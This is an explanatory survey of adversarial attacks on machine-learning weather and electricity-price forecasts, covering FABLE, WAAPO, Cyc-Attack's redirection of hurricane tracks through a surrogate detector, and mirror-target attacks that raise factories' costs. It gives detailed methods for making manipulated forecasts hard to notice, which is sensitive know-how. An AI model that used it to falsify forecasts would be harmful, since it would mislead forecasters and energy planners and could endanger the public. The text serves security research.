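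Other learned models may not turn an unnatural input into natural-looking weather as readily as GenCast. *Can AI Weather Models Predict Beyond Two Weeks?* (2026) added strong random noise to the inputs of five models and let them run. Aurora and SFNO gradually removed the noise and produced realistic maps. Pangu also reduced the noise but ended up with physically unrealistic maps, and the forecasts of AIFS and GraphCast were severely disturbed. An attacker's perturbation is much smaller and far from random, so these results don't apply directly to attacks, but they suggest that whether an attacked forecast looks real could depend on the model.

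Because GenCast generates realistic weather, it can also be used to construct the perturbation. *Guided Diffusion Sampling for Precipitation Forecast Interventions* (2026) uses it to find physically plausible changes that alter a rainfall forecast. This addresses a weakness of the attack by Imgrund and colleagues, which constrains each variable separately and doesn't require the altered temperature, pressure and wind to be consistent with each other.

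### FABLE

Deng and colleagues set three criteria for a successful attack in FABLE, and only faithfulness concerns the forecast:

- *Closeness* is the size of the change to the input.
- *Faithfulness* is the difference between the attacked forecast and the attacker's target, measured separately inside and outside the target region.
- *Realism* is how well the altered input keeps the patterns of the original in space and time.

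Moran's I measures spatial patterns and is high when nearby places have similar values. The correlation between a location's values at different times measures patterns in time. On these measures, an attack scores well on realism if it barely changes either statistic, regardless of what the resulting forecast looks like.

FABLE works by directing most of the perturbation into fine detail. Take two neighbouring temperatures, 20 and 22 °C. A Haar wavelet transform replaces such a pair with its sum and its difference, each divided by √2. If the attacker changes only the difference, the temperatures might become 19.5 and 22.5 °C, but their average is still 21 °C. Applying the transform along latitude, longitude and time turns every block of eight input values into eight components, namely an overall average and seven kinds of difference. With Cₖ for the original components and C′ₖ for the altered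 ones, the attack minimises

‖f(x′) − Y*‖ / √n + λ Σ ωₖ ‖Cₖ − C′ₖ‖

where x′ is the altered input, Y* is the target forecast and n is the number of forecast values. The weight ωₖ is 0.8 for differences along one dimension, 0.5 for differences along two, and 0.2 for differences along all three. Changes to the finest detail are therefore the cheapest. The attack apparently leaves the overall averages alone. Deng and colleagues prove that, for perturbations of the same maximum size, changes to fine detail have a smaller worst-case effect on the correlations than changes to averages, provided that the fine detail is weaker to begin with, as it usually is in weather data.

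A hard limit of 2.5 standard deviations also applies to the change in any input value, but it is very loose. For the global temperature data, it would allow a change of more than 50 °C. In practice, the penalty keeps the input close to the original.

Deng and colleagues control how the manipulated forecast looks only through the target, an edited copy of the model's own forecast. In this copy, they raise or lower the temperature at a chosen place by 9 to 10 °C, with smaller changes at the time steps before and after. On a coarse global grid, they also change the eight neighbouring cells, by an amount that falls with distance. On the finer North American grid, they change only the cell containing the chosen city.

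The cells of the North American grid are about 100 km apart, so an attack that matched its target exactly would recreate the mismatch between the two towns. If the model also warmed the neighbouring cells, that warming would count as an error outside the target region. The smoother target on the global grid is more believable, although each cell there spans about 600 km from north to south.

The tests used two learned models. CLCRN forecast temperature and precipitation for 1,320 locations in North America over 12 days, and a modified FourCastNet forecast temperature and solar radiation for 2,048 locations worldwide over three days. Each model predicted one variable at a time, so no attack could create a conflict between variables such as temperature and pressure. For temperature forecasts, the table compares FABLE with ordinary PGD and ALA, an earlier attack that uses the Adam optimiser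 to adapt its step sizes. Lower values are better in every column. The units differ between the two datasets, so only rows from the same dataset are comparable.

| Data and attack | Error inside the target region | Error outside it | Change to the input |
|---|---|---|---|
| North America, FABLE | 0.37 | 1.31 | 0.014 |
| North America, ALA | 0.36 | 2.40 | 0.015 |
| North America, PGD | 0.41 | 9.75 | 0.035 |
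| Global, FABLE | 3.05 | 21.59 | 0.009 |
| Global, ALA | 0.63 | 14.46 | 0.021 |
| Global, PGD | 0.69 | 36.60 | 0.021 |

Deng and colleagues write that FABLE consistently causes smaller errors outside the target region than the other gradient-based attacks. Their results show this for three of the four datasets, but not for global temperature. On that dataset, ALA came closer to the target both inside and outside the region, and FABLE did better only on the input. An attacker worried mainly about people looking at the forecast would have preferred ALA there.

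On the North American temperature data, raising the penalty weight λ from 0 to 10⁻⁵ reduced the change to the input from 0.030 to 0.0025, while the error inside the target region rose only from 0.38 to 0.46. The error outside the region fell slightly, from 1.36 to 1.17. Even without the penalty, FABLE disturbed the rest of the forecast much less than ALA did, so this advantage seems to come from working with wavelet components. At λ = 10⁻³, the attack largely failed, with an error of 2.05 inside the region. Oddly, the error outside also rose, to 4.29, although an attack that shrinks toward zero should leave the rest of the forecast unchanged.

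### WAAPO

*Forecasting Fails* describes WAAPO (Weather Adaptive Adversarial Perturbation Optimization), an attack that steers FourCastNet's forecast towards a complete weather state instead of a local change. The version of FourCastNet used in the study predicts 20 variables on a 721 by 1,440 grid. WAAPO alters the starting state so that the 24-hour forecast resembles the weather 120 hours ahead. This target has the right season, and because the two times are exactly four days apart, it also has day and night in the right places.

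The attack minimises the squared distance to the target plus two penalties, and it can also restrict which inputs change:

| Restriction | Where it acts |
|---|---|
| Change only the temperature 2 m above the ground | Input |
| Change only a rectangle over South America | Input |
| Keep each variable below a maximum value | Input and the forecasts for 6, 12 and 18 hours |
| Keep each variable's total variation below a limit | Input and the forecasts for 6, 12 and 18 hours |
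| Match the target state | Forecast for 24 hours |

Total variation is the sum of the differences between neighbouring grid points, so it is high for a jagged map. Each penalty is zero unless a map exceeds that penalty's limit. Of the three attacks, only WAAPO has a penalty on how the forecast looks before the target time. At the target time, it relies on the target being plausible.

The penalties are easy to satisfy because each variable has a single limit for the whole world. The maximum comes from the most extreme value in a five-day forecast, so the limits would prevent a temperature that occurs nowhere on Earth, but Antarctica could be as warm as a desert without a penalty. Similarly, a jagged patch over one country can go unpenalised if the rest of the map is smooth enough.

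When the attack was unrestricted, the 24-hour temperature forecast was closer to the target than to the actual temperatures at that time. The result was similar when the attack could change only the temperature in the starting state. Wind and surface pressure then kept their original values, although they normally vary with temperature, so the variables in the altered starting state were no longer consistent with one another. The published forecast maps show only temperature, so readers can't tell from them whether the other forecast variables matched it.

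The attack on South America was less successful. The changes to the forecast stayed within the region, but the temperatures there didn't match the target. *Forecasting Fails* suggests that the model mixes information from neighbouring areas, which dilutes a local change. But the rectangle, at 200 by 300 grid points or 50 by 75 degrees, was too large to call local. The penalty on total variation helped the perturbation blend into the input better, whereas without it the perturbation was a visible patch with sharp edges.

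The perturbations were small by the study's measure, which is their overall size relative to random noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 for every variable at every grid point. Noise of this size hardly affects FourCastNet's average forecast. The worldwide change to temperature was 0.565 times the size of the noise, and the change over South America was 0.105 times its size. But the noise is spread over 20 variables, while the attack changes only temperature. At the values it changes, the worldwide perturbation is about 0.565 × √20, or 2.5, times as strong as the noise. The South American one, which also covers only 6% of the grid, is about twice as strong as the noise.

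This may be a large change in degrees. FourCastNet normally receives each variable in units of its standard deviation, which for temperature is about 21 °C in the global data that Deng and colleagues used. If the same units apply here, the typical change to the starting temperatures was more than 10 °C, and a forecaster who looked at the starting map would probably notice it.

*Forecasting Fails* presents displacing hurricanes as a possible use, but all its experiments concern temperature. It also doesn't measure how plausible the forecasts are or include forecasters' judgments of them.

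### Generating cyclones for research

Climate researchers use the same kind of optimisation to simulate extreme weather, as Whittaker and Di Luca did with the heat wave of 2021. They argue that it finds rare cases with a fraction of the computation a traditional ensemble needs. Researchers also need realistic results, even though they have no observer to deceive, because an impossible storm can't help them assess real risks.

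In *Exploring Adversarial Attacks in AI Weather Models*, Froelich and Engelke (2026) applied standard attacks to tropical cyclones in Operational GraphCast, at quarter-degree resolution. The attacks controlled the storms' tracks effectively but did not produce realistic gradients, meaning the rates at which temperature, wind and geopotential (a measure of the height of pressure surfaces) change from place to place. In a real cyclone, these gradients are steep near the centre.

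Learned models often blur such features even without an attack. Training usually minimises the squared error, which penalises a sharp storm in slightly the wrong place twice, once where the storm should be and once where the model predicted it, so a blurred storm scores better. The attacks made the blurring worse, even in a version of GraphCast given extra training to represent fine detail.

The grid in the Katrina experiment was too coarse to reveal this problem. At one degree, grid points are about 110 km apart from north to south, and the eye of a hurricane is usually smaller than that. The displaced storm followed a believable path, but the experiment could not show whether its core was realistic.

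Whether extra blurring would expose an attack depends on what forecasters are used to. Rice University's *AI weather models show promise for hurricane forecasts* reports that leading models predict storm tracks well but have physical limitations in simulating tropical cyclones. A forecaster who knows these limitations may accept a somewhat blurred storm as normal for the model. To test this, researchers would have to compare manipulated storm forecasts with both the same model's untouched forecasts and real cyclones.

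Neural networks tend to learn broad patterns more readily than fine ones, and earlier research has linked this tendency to adversarial perturbations. Froelich and Engelke also planned to use these findings to make the cyclones less blurred, but their conference abstract gives no results.

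## Why did manipulated cyclone tracks scatter and zigzag, and what corrected them?

People preparing for a tropical cyclone look mostly at its track, the line through the storm's predicted positions. *Adversarial Attacks on Downstream Weather Forecasting Models*, published in October 2025 and since revised, describes Cyc-Attack, which tries to replace this line with one the attacker has drawn. Several of the researchers had also worked on FABLE. In one example, the forecast path of Hurricane Irene turns from its original course towards a region with many oil refineries, which could disturb energy prices and leave the East Coast unprepared.

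The simplest form of the attack scattered false cyclones across the map. Fixing that made the tracks zigzag, so the researchers had to add a second correction.

### From the forecast to the track

The version of GraphCast in the study forecasts pressure, wind, temperature and other variables every six hours on a one-degree grid. It doesn't output cyclone tracks, so a separate program, TempestExtremes, finds the cyclones in its forecasts using rules written by experts.

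TempestExtremes first looks for possible storm centres at each time step. A centre must be a minimum in sea-level pressure, with no deeper minimum within 6 degrees, and the pressure must rise by 2 hPa in every direction within 5.5 degrees. (The study gives 200 hPa, evidently a slip for 200 Pa, because no storm on Earth is that deep.) The air higher up must also be warm, as it is in the core of a tropical cyclone. TempestExtremes checks this from the thickness of the layer between the 500 and 300 hPa pressure surfaces, which is greater where the air is warmer.

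The program then joins the centres into tracks, allowing up to 8 degrees between consecutive positions. A track must last at least 54 hours and include at least ten time steps with winds of 10 m/s or more, over low ground and within 50 degrees of the equator.

PGD can't work through these rules because they give no usable gradient. Lowering the pressure slightly usually changes nothing, until the pressure crosses a threshold and a cyclone appears. An attacker could instead estimate a gradient from many queries. The researchers tried RGE, an existing method of this kind, on ten cases. After about an hour and a half, it showed no clear sign of converging, and it never produced the target track.

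The researchers therefore trained a surrogate model, the segmentation network DeepLabV3+, to imitate the cyclone detector TempestExtremes. The surrogate takes the same four inputs as TempestExtremes (pressure, wind speed, thickness and elevation) and gives each grid cell a probability of containing a cyclone. It treats each time step separately, so it works for forecasts of any length. The attack follows the surrogate's gradient, and the researchers then run the real TempestExtremes on the altered forecast to see which tracks it finds.

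The researchers automatically generate a complete track as the attack's target. It starts where the original track starts and gradually turns away, but covers the same distance in each step, so the false storm travels at the same speed as the original. If a forecast contains several storms, each attack redirects only one and is meant to leave the others' tracks unchanged.

### False cyclones across the map

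A world map divided into one-degree cells has 180 × 360 = 64,800 cells, and a cyclone's centre occupies only one at a time. The researchers' test maps averaged fewer than one cyclone centre each. A network that never predicted a cyclone would classify more than 99.99% of cells correctly, so ordinary training can easily produce a surrogate model that misses the storms.

To prevent this, the researchers used a variant of the focal loss, which is common in object detection:

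L = −Σ [ (1 − p)² z log p + p² (1 − z) log(1 − p) ], summed over all cells

Here p is the predicted probability of a cyclone in a cell, and z is the label, 1 for a cyclone and 0 for none. The squared factors, which the cross-entropy lacks, reduce the contribution of cells that the network already gets right. An empty cell with a predicted probability of 0.01 has a factor of 0.0001, while one with a probability of 0.9 has a factor of 0.81. Tens of thousands of easy cells therefore can't outweigh the few difficult ones.

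With this loss alone, the surrogate model detected 99% of the real cyclone cells, but it also labelled 0.67% of empty cells as cyclones (a false-positive rate of 0.0067). On a map of 64,800 cells, that is about 434 false cyclone cells. The researchers suspect that the focal loss is unsuitable for isolated points because it concentrates on uncertain cells. In photographs, these often lie along the edges of objects, but a cyclone that occupies a single cell has no edge to learn.

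Their remedy was kernel dilation, which enlarges each cyclone in the training labels. A cell at distance d from the centre gets the label

z = exp(−d² / 2σ²) if d ≤ R, and 0 otherwise

R is the dilation radius, and σ determines how quickly the labels fall off with distance. If σ were one cell, the four nearest neighbours would get 0.61 and the diagonal ones 0.37. Where the surroundings of two storms overlap, each cell takes the higher value. This gives the network a small, soft-edged patch to learn instead of a point.

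| Dilation radius (cells) | False-positive rate | False cyclone cells per map | Real cyclone cells missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0067 | 434 | 1% |
| 1 | 0.0001 | 6 | 41% |
| 2 | 0.0002 | 13 | 19% |
| 3 | 0.0007 | 45 | 7% |
| 5 | 0.0014 | 91 | 6% |

The researchers chose a radius of 2 as a compromise. The 13 or so remaining false cells are probably mostly harmless. The network has learned to mark the area around each storm, and a disc of radius 2 contains 13 cells, so many of the false cells may just be neighbours of a real centre. The published maps fit this explanation, since the predictions form compact clusters where TempestExtremes finds storms. But the surrogate model now misses almost a fifth of the real cyclone cells.

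The attack has the same difficulty. When the target map contained only the exact positions of the false track, PGD often produced forecasts in which the surrogate model detected cyclones in many other places. Cyc-Attack therefore dilates the target as well, with a radius of one cell in the main experiments. This makes the loss a surrogate, because the attacker wants a storm at one point but the loss targets a patch around it.

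### When the surrogate model is wrong from the start

An attack on a surrogate model can stop too early because of the model's mistakes. If the attacker wants a cyclone in a cell where TempestExtremes detects none, but the surrogate model already detects one, the loss for that cell is close to zero. The attack then hardly changes the forecast there, and TempestExtremes still detects no cyclone. The opposite mistake can also stop the attack too early, when the attacker wants to remove a cyclone that the surrogate model missed. This can't be rare, because the surrogate model misses many real cyclone cells.

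Cyc-Attack handles both cases with a calibration mask, a list of cells it compiles before changing anything. A cell is on the list if its target differs from the original TempestExtremes result but matches the surrogate model's prediction. For these cells, the attack drops the squared factors and uses the ordinary cross-entropy.

If the surrogate model gives a false cyclone a probability of 0.9, the factor (1 − p)² would cut the loss there to a hundredth of the cross-entropy. Without the factor, the attack keeps raising the probability, and the changes that do so may eventually create a storm that meets the real detector's rules. The mask also makes the whole run less likely to end too soon, since the attack stops once the loss has not changed significantly for 15 rounds.

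The mask can't correct the surrogate model's errors. If the surrogate associates the wrong pattern with a cyclone, following its gradient further won't help. The researchers didn't test Cyc-Attack without the mask, so it's unclear how much the mask contributes.

### Zigzag tracks

Dilating the target made the storm tracks zigzag. A one-cell target leaves only one correct position for the storm at each time step, but a radius of 1 allows five cells and a radius of 2 allows 13. TempestExtremes reduces each storm to a single point of lowest pressure, which may lie to the left of the intended path at one time step and to the right at the next. The track zigzags when the program joins these points.

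With a radius of 2, the storm could jump sideways by up to four cells, or about 440 km, in six hours. That is several times the usual speed of a tropical cyclone. TempestExtremes wouldn't reject the jump, because its limit is 8 degrees per step, but someone looking at the track would probably notice it.

To correct the zigzags, the researchers tied the size of the changes to their distance from the storm. Let d be the distance from a cell to the nearest point of either the original or the target track at that time step. Cyc-Attack uses two weights:

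w₁ = exp(−d² / 2σ₁²)

w₂ = 1 − exp(−d² / 2σ₂²)

The first weight multiplies the PGD step. Ordinary sign-based steps are the same size everywhere, so an attack on one storm can disturb the forecast on the other side of the world. In Cyc-Attack, only cells on the two tracks change by a full step. If σ₁ were 2 degrees, a cell 4 degrees away would change by 14% of a step, and one 8 degrees away by 0.03%.

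The second weight belongs to a penalty on changes to the forecast. With Y for the original forecast and Y′ for the altered one, the total loss is

L_track + λ Σ (w₂ · (Y′ − Y))²

L_track is the focal-type loss with the dilated target and the calibration mask. The penalty is zero on the two tracks and grows with the distance d from them, so the attacker doesn't need an exempt zone with a sharp boundary. Including the original track in d matters because the attack also has to remove the old storm.

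Neither the weights nor any other part of the loss measures how sharply the storm turns or how fast it moves, and the loss adds up the time steps without comparing them. The tracks can become smooth only because the target is smooth and the weights keep the changes near the target.

This may be why the correction is incomplete. In the published examples, Cyc-Attack's tracks zigzagged more as the dilation radius grew, apparently even with both weights in place. Larger radii also produced more false tracks. The small radius used in the main experiments therefore seems to be part of the correction.

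### How often the attack succeeded

The larger test set started with 285 cases, but the researchers kept only the 149 in which TempestExtremes found a track in the original forecast. A second set contains ten cases of major cyclones.

*Adversarial Attacks on Downstream Weather Forecasting Models* counts the target track as found if at least half of its positions lie within one degree (about 111 km) of the closest predicted track. A predicted track is a false alarm if it doesn't overlap the target or overlaps it only at the starting point. The second condition covers cases where the original track remains, since it starts in the same place as the target.

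The table compares Cyc-Attack with two reduced versions of itself and three earlier methods, ALA, AOWF and TAAOWPF. ALA was also compared with FABLE. AOWF is the attack on GenCast that uses a schedule of step sizes, and TAAOWPF is a PGD attack originally designed for wind-power forecasts. All the attacks use the same surrogate model.

| Attack | Target found, 285 cases | False alarms, 285 cases | Target found, 10 major cyclones | False alarms, 10 major cyclones |
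|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyc-Attack | 56% | 5% | 75% | 8% |
| Without dilation | 28% | 9% | 50% | 21% |
| Without distance weights | 7% | 53% | 3% | 89% |
| ALA | 32% | 14% | 22% | 59% |
| AOWF | 30% | 15% | 10% | 70% |
| TAAOWPF | 10% | 60% | 2% | 88% |

The table uses the study's later figures of 7% and 53% for the attack without distance weights on the larger set. An earlier version listed 10% and 60%, but every figure in that row was identical to TAAOWPF's, which looks like a copying error.

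Removing the distance weights hurt performance far more than removing dilation. The version with dilation but no weights did worse than ALA and AOWF, which have neither. Dilation therefore seems to help only if something else keeps the changes close to the tracks. With the weights, adding dilation doubles the success rate on the larger set, from 28% to 56%.

This difference is unlikely to be due to chance. With 149 cases, a rough 95% interval for Cyc-Attack's success rate is 48% to 64%, well above the other attacks' rates. The evidence from the major cyclones is weaker. With ten independent cases, an observed rate of 75% would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 45% to 90%, so the difference between 75% and 50% could easily be due to chance. The drop to 3% without the distance weights is too large to be explained that way.

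The success criterion is lenient enough that a track can follow the target for half its length, then go elsewhere, and still count as a success. Cyc-Attack missed 70% of the target positions on the larger set and 44% on the major cyclones when judged cell by cell. The criterion also doesn't penalize zigzags. A track that alternated between 100 km left and 100 km right of the target at each time step would score perfectly, because every position would be within one degree of the target.

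The evidence that the distance weights make tracks look realistic comes from pictures of a few storms, including typhoons Haiyan and Megi. The researchers didn't ask forecasters to judge the tracks. They also didn't compare the turns and speeds of the manipulated storms with those of real ones, which would have been a more direct test.

### A believable track on an odd map

Most of these results concern changes to GraphCast's finished forecast, which the attacker has to make before TempestExtremes reads it. The researchers point out that a forecast's provider and its users are often separate organisations, so an attacker might alter the data in transit. They also mention a 2014 intrusion at the US weather agency NOAA that disrupted satellite data. This shows that attackers can get into such systems, though the intrusion affected observations and not a finished forecast.

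The average difference between the original and altered forecasts hides local changes because it covers the whole world. On the larger set, it was only 0.0003 for Cyc-Attack, compared with about 0.045 for ALA and AOWF and 0.175 for TAAOWPF. If Cyc-Attack's figure is in standard deviations per cell, its changes on one map add up to about 19 standard deviations. If those changes were concentrated in 20 cells, each cell would change by almost one standard deviation, which could be easy to see.

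Each change was limited to ten standard deviations, but this limit had no effect because the attack took at most 1,000 steps of 0.01 standard deviations and so could not exceed it. Only the distance weights, the penalty and the stopping rule limited the changes.

No weather model processes the maps that Cyc-Attack alters, so nothing adjusts the rest of the atmosphere to the new storm. In the attacks on GenCast, the model made these adjustments itself. Cyc-Attack's loss depends only on the variables that the detector uses. These don't include rainfall or humidity, so the attack, as the loss is written, leaves both unchanged. A forecaster who laid the rainfall map over the new track might find the heaviest rain still following the old track.

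The winds around the storm could also reveal the attack. According to Google DeepMind (2026), massive global air currents steer a cyclone. Cyc-Attack's distance weights suppress changes far from the tracks, so these currents stay almost the same, and the false storm may move in a direction they wouldn't carry it. The weights make the shape of the track more plausible, but they may make the whole forecast look less consistent to an expert who compares the track with the surrounding winds.

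### Altering GraphCast's input

The researchers also tried to produce a false track by changing only the data that GraphCast starts from. Their method uses the forecast from the first attack as an intermediate target:

minimise L_track + λ_Y · L_Y over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

L_track again rewards the desired track, and the distance-based penalty now applies to the input. L_Y measures how far GraphCast's new forecast is from Y′, the altered forecast that Cyc-Attack has already found.

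The attack needed both L_track and L_Y. With L_track alone, the original storm disappeared but no storm appeared on the target path. With L_Y alone, the first few positions of the target track appeared, but part of the original track remained. The final method also gives different weights to the areas around the original track, around the target track and elsewhere. It works in three phases, first removing the old storm, then creating the new one, and finally refining both together.

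They report this attack for a single storm, in a forecast starting on 26 October 2020. The revised study names the storm as Hurricane Zeta, which fits the dates, while an earlier version named it Hurricane Delta. The attack removed most of the original track. The new track matched the first two positions of the target but later bent back towards where the original had ended. The target starts where the original does, so one of the two matching positions may have required no change.

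The altered input also brought back some of the scatter. Cyc-Attack had changed the forecast only around the tracks, but the changes GraphCast produced from the altered input were more diffuse and noisy, and some appeared well away from the intended path. The wind changed over much of the Gulf of Mexico and the nearby Caribbean.

Attacking GraphCast's input is harder than altering the forecast because the attacker controls much less. An attacker who alters the forecast can move the storm separately at every time step. The input covers only two time steps, and changes to it have to produce the right position at every later step, after the model has spread them through the atmosphere. The success rates of 56% and 75% therefore don't apply to attacks on the input.

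Froelich and Engelke controlled cyclone tracks by attacking GraphCast's starting state, but they give no success rate. Shifting a storm in a general direction is also easier than making it pass through a series of chosen points.

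## What if the attacker wants to raise someone's costs rather than change a forecast?

A false forecast does harm only when someone acts on it. For example, a factory shifts production to hours when it expects cheap electricity, and a grid operator charges batteries according to the solar power it expects. An attacker who wants to make such plans expensive has to work through both the model that produces the forecast and the program that turns it into a plan.

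### From forecast to cost

Let ŷ be the forecast, y what actually happens, and C(z, y) the cost of a plan z. The planning program trusts the forecast and picks the plan z(ŷ) that would be cheapest if ŷ were true. Lee, Jin and Lee (2026), in *Decision-Focused Learning via Tangent-Space Projection of Prediction Error*, measure the damage from a wrong forecast by the regret, the extra cost compared with planning on the truth:

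regret = C(z(ŷ), y) − C(z(y), y)

The last term doesn't depend on the forecast, so an attacker who maximises the cost also maximises the regret. The problem is then

maximise C(z(f(x + δ)), y) over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

The attacker doesn't know y in advance and has to use something in its place, such as the model's own unaltered forecast.

Targeting someone's costs is direct optimisation, and it can produce very strange forecasts. Suppose an operator buys generation to match the forecast demand and pays a high price to cover any shortfall. The costliest forecast is then zero demand for the whole day, which the operator would dismiss at once.

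### A factory that picks the cheapest hour

A tiny forecast error can change the plan even when a large one may cost nothing. Suppose a factory has to run a furnace for one of four hours, using 100 MWh, and picks the hour with the lowest forecast price. The actual prices turn out to be €38, €52, €72 and €93 per MWh.

| Forecast (€/MWh) | 1 pm | 2 pm | 5 pm | 7 pm | Average change | Hour chosen | Extra cost |
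|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched | 40 | 41 | 70 | 89 | – | 1 pm | – |
| Two hours swapped | 41 | 40 | 70 | 89 | 0.5 | 2 pm | €1,400 |
| Everything raised by 50 | 90 | 91 | 120 | 139 | 50 | 1 pm | €0 |
| Mirrored around the mean | 80 | 79 | 50 | 31 | 39 | 7 pm | €5,500 |
| Flattened | 65 | 65 | 70 | 64 | 18.5 | 7 pm | €5,500 |

Raising every price by €50 produces the largest error in the table, but it doesn't change the ranking of the hours by price, so the plan stays the same. Swapping the prices of the two cheapest hours changes each by only €1, too little to notice on a chart, but it makes the furnace run an hour later.

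The swap is expensive here only because the untouched forecast was already €11 too low for 2 pm. If that forecast had been exactly right, running at 2 pm would have cost €100 more. In general, when a factory wrongly picks one hour over another, the difference between their actual prices can't exceed the sum of the forecast errors for those hours. An attacker who barely changes the forecast therefore depends on the model's existing errors for most of the damage.

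To do the most damage, the attacker has to make 7 pm look like the cheapest hour, although evening electricity is usually expensive. The mirrored forecast does this by inverting the day's prices. The flattened one has the same effect with less than half the change, and might pass for a day with unusually steady prices. But for a factory that runs for many hours a day, the costliest plan uses all the most expensive hours, so the forecast has to place every one of them below the cheap ones.

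The example also shows why PGD has trouble maximizing the cost directly. As the forecast for 7 pm falls from €89, the cost stays the same until that hour becomes the cheapest, and then it jumps. The gradient is therefore zero almost everywhere, as it is for the classification error. Lee and colleagues describe this problem for discrete decisions in general. Researchers who train forecasting models to support such decisions often replace the regret with a smoother upper bound, add a term that makes the plan respond gradually, or average over random changes to the forecast. Attackers can use a surrogate loss for the same reason.

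An attacker can sometimes optimise the cost directly. *Synthesizing Grid Data with Cyber Resilience and Privacy Guarantees* (2025) describes an attack that changes the electricity loads reported to a grid operator, with no forecasting model in between. The attacker solves a two-level problem, choosing loads that maximise the cost of the plan the operator would then consider cheapest. To avoid detection, the attacker keeps the total load the same. This deceives an operator who checks only the total, but the individual loads may still look abnormal together.

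### Which errors affect the plan

When the plan responds smoothly, Lee and colleagues derive exactly which part of a forecast error matters. They rescale the error in the forecast prices by how strongly the plan responds in each direction, then remove every component that the constraints prevent the plan from following. This gives the gradient of the regret, as long as the error doesn't change which constraints are binding.

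Suppose the factory now spreads a fixed daily output over n hours. Besides the electricity, each hour's output z causes wear that costs (h/2)·z², where h is a constant. If no other limit applies, the formula implies that

regret = (1/2h) · Σ (eᵢ − ē)²

where eᵢ is the price error in hour i and ē is the average error over the day. The total squared error has one more part:

Σ eᵢ² = nē² + Σ (eᵢ − ē)²

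An attacker who maximises total squared error may put most of the budget into the mean-error term, nē², which shifts the whole price curve. This shift costs the factory nothing, because its output is fixed and higher prices at every hour give it no reason to move production.

*When Forecast Accuracy Fails* (Falezza, 2026) found a similar pattern without any attacker, in a simulation of a battery trading on the German intraday market. The battery's schedule depends mainly on how the hours rank by price. Kendall's τ measures how well a forecast reproduces this ranking, with 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for no relation. When τ was above a threshold somewhere between 0.85 and 0.95, the battery earned at least 97% of what it would have earned with perfect knowledge of prices. It earned 33% with a forecast that repeated the previous day's prices, which had a τ near zero.

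At a τ of 0.9, one pair of time slots in twenty is in the wrong order, but the battery loses almost no earnings because random errors mostly swap slots with similar prices. An attacker would choose more harmful swaps, so the threshold doesn't show that a battery is safe. The study doesn't make ordinary accuracy irrelevant either, because the five real forecasts that Falezza compared ranked the same by average error as by earnings. The threshold rose to between 0.95 and 0.99 when the simulated forecasts had the same spread of prices as the real market.

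### Manipulated electricity prices

In *Does Demand Response Increase Vulnerability to Cyber Attacks by Adversarial Data Modifications?*, Kortmann and Cramer (2026) tested attacks on factories that plan around electricity prices, a practice called demand response. A neural network predicted the next day's 24 hourly prices on the German market from forecasts of demand, wind and solar power and from the previous day's prices. An optimisation program then scheduled production to minimise the predicted electricity bill, within limits on power, storage and how quickly the plant could change its output. The researchers calculated the actual bill using the real prices from November 2024.

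The attacker wants to raise that bill, but neither attack in the study optimises it. Both pursue a substitute, using white-box access to the price model and ten PGD steps. The untargeted attack maximises the squared difference from the original forecast. The mirror attack instead aims at a complete target curve:

target = μ − 3(ŷ − μ)

where ŷ is the original price forecast and μ is its average over the day. Cheap hours become expensive and expensive ones cheap, and the factor of three exaggerates the reversal. In the furnace example, the target would be €120, €117, €30 and −€27. A curve like that is hardly plausible, but the attack doesn't need to reach it. Its purpose is to give PGD a direction that changes the order of the hours, without computing a gradient through the scheduling program.

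The mirror attack raised the factories' costs much more than the untargeted attack did, even though the untargeted attack caused errors two to three times as large, measured against the original forecast. At an extreme perturbation budget of 1.0, about one standard deviation of each input, the untargeted attack pushed the whole price curve down on the example day, while the mirror attack roughly inverted the curve around its mean. In tests on a simplified plant, the untargeted attack left costs almost unchanged up to a budget of 0.1. At 0.5, the plant still kept more than 70% of its savings from demand response under the untargeted attack, but lost all of them under the mirror attack.

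Kortmann and Cramer checked this explanation by measuring how much of the optimal solution changed. The scheduling problem for the simplified plant is a linear program, so its best solution lies at a corner of the set of allowed plans. A price change alters the plan only if it is large enough, and in the right direction, to make another corner cheaper. The mirror attack changed the plan more than the untargeted attack did, and plants with more spare capacity changed their plans more.

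They also modelled four industrial processes that use electrolysis. The table shows the savings from demand response in November 2024 and how much the mirror attack added to each bill.

| Process | Savings without an attack | Added cost, ε = 0.05 | Added cost, ε = 0.1 | Added cost, ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copper | €81,000 | €1,200 | €2,900 | €60,400 |
| Chlorine and alkali | €9,000 | €100 | €600 | €8,000 |
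| Aluminium | €305,000 | €3,500 | €16,800 | €401,500 |
| Hydrogen | €896,000 | €10,100 | €40,900 | €785,500 |

At a budget of 0.1, the attack eliminated about 4 to 7% of the savings and raised the month's electricity bill by 0.2 to 0.6%. At a budget of 0.5, it raised the bill by roughly 4 to 11%, and the aluminium plant would have done better to ignore the forecast and run at constant power.

Kortmann and Cramer treat 0.1 as the largest budget that might escape notice, based on altered inputs they plotted for one day in November. Above 0.1, the inputs differed clearly from the originals, and at 0.5 the wind forecast had conspicuous jumps. They also removed physically impossible values, such as solar power at night. The 0.1 limit is their own visual judgement, which they didn't test with plant operators or a detector.

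The study has no comparable limit for the price forecast. It publishes price curves only for the extreme budget of 1.0, so readers can't tell how odd the forecast looked when the inputs still seemed normal. An operator used to high evening prices would probably question the inverted curve. At a budget of 0.1, the schedules changed little, and the forecast may well have kept its usual shape.

The attack's effect also depended on the season. In summer, abundant solar power lowers midday prices and gives the price curve a strong shape, which the mirror attack had trouble inverting. Demand response remained profitable in summer even at a budget of 0.5, while in winter the savings fell to around zero. The most harmful summer forecasts would also have been the ones that most contradicted the normal pattern, which the model had learned from two years of data.

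Kortmann and Cramer describe their mirror target as a simple heuristic and expect that better-designed targets could cause larger losses than these. The mirror target reverses the curve at every hour, although some reversals don't affect the plan, as the flattened forecast for the furnace showed. However, a real attacker would rarely have white-box access to a company's price model.

### Backdoors that aim at the plan

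An attacker can plant a backdoor in a forecasting model, as in a segmentation model, by tampering with its training data. *BadTime* (2025) explains that a trigger then makes the model output a pattern the attacker chose in advance.

Earlier attacks used simple shapes. *BACKTIME* (2024) tested three, including a cone and an upward trend. Such a shape can cause a large forecast error without greatly harming whoever uses the forecast. It may also be physically impossible, such as a peak in solar power after sunset.

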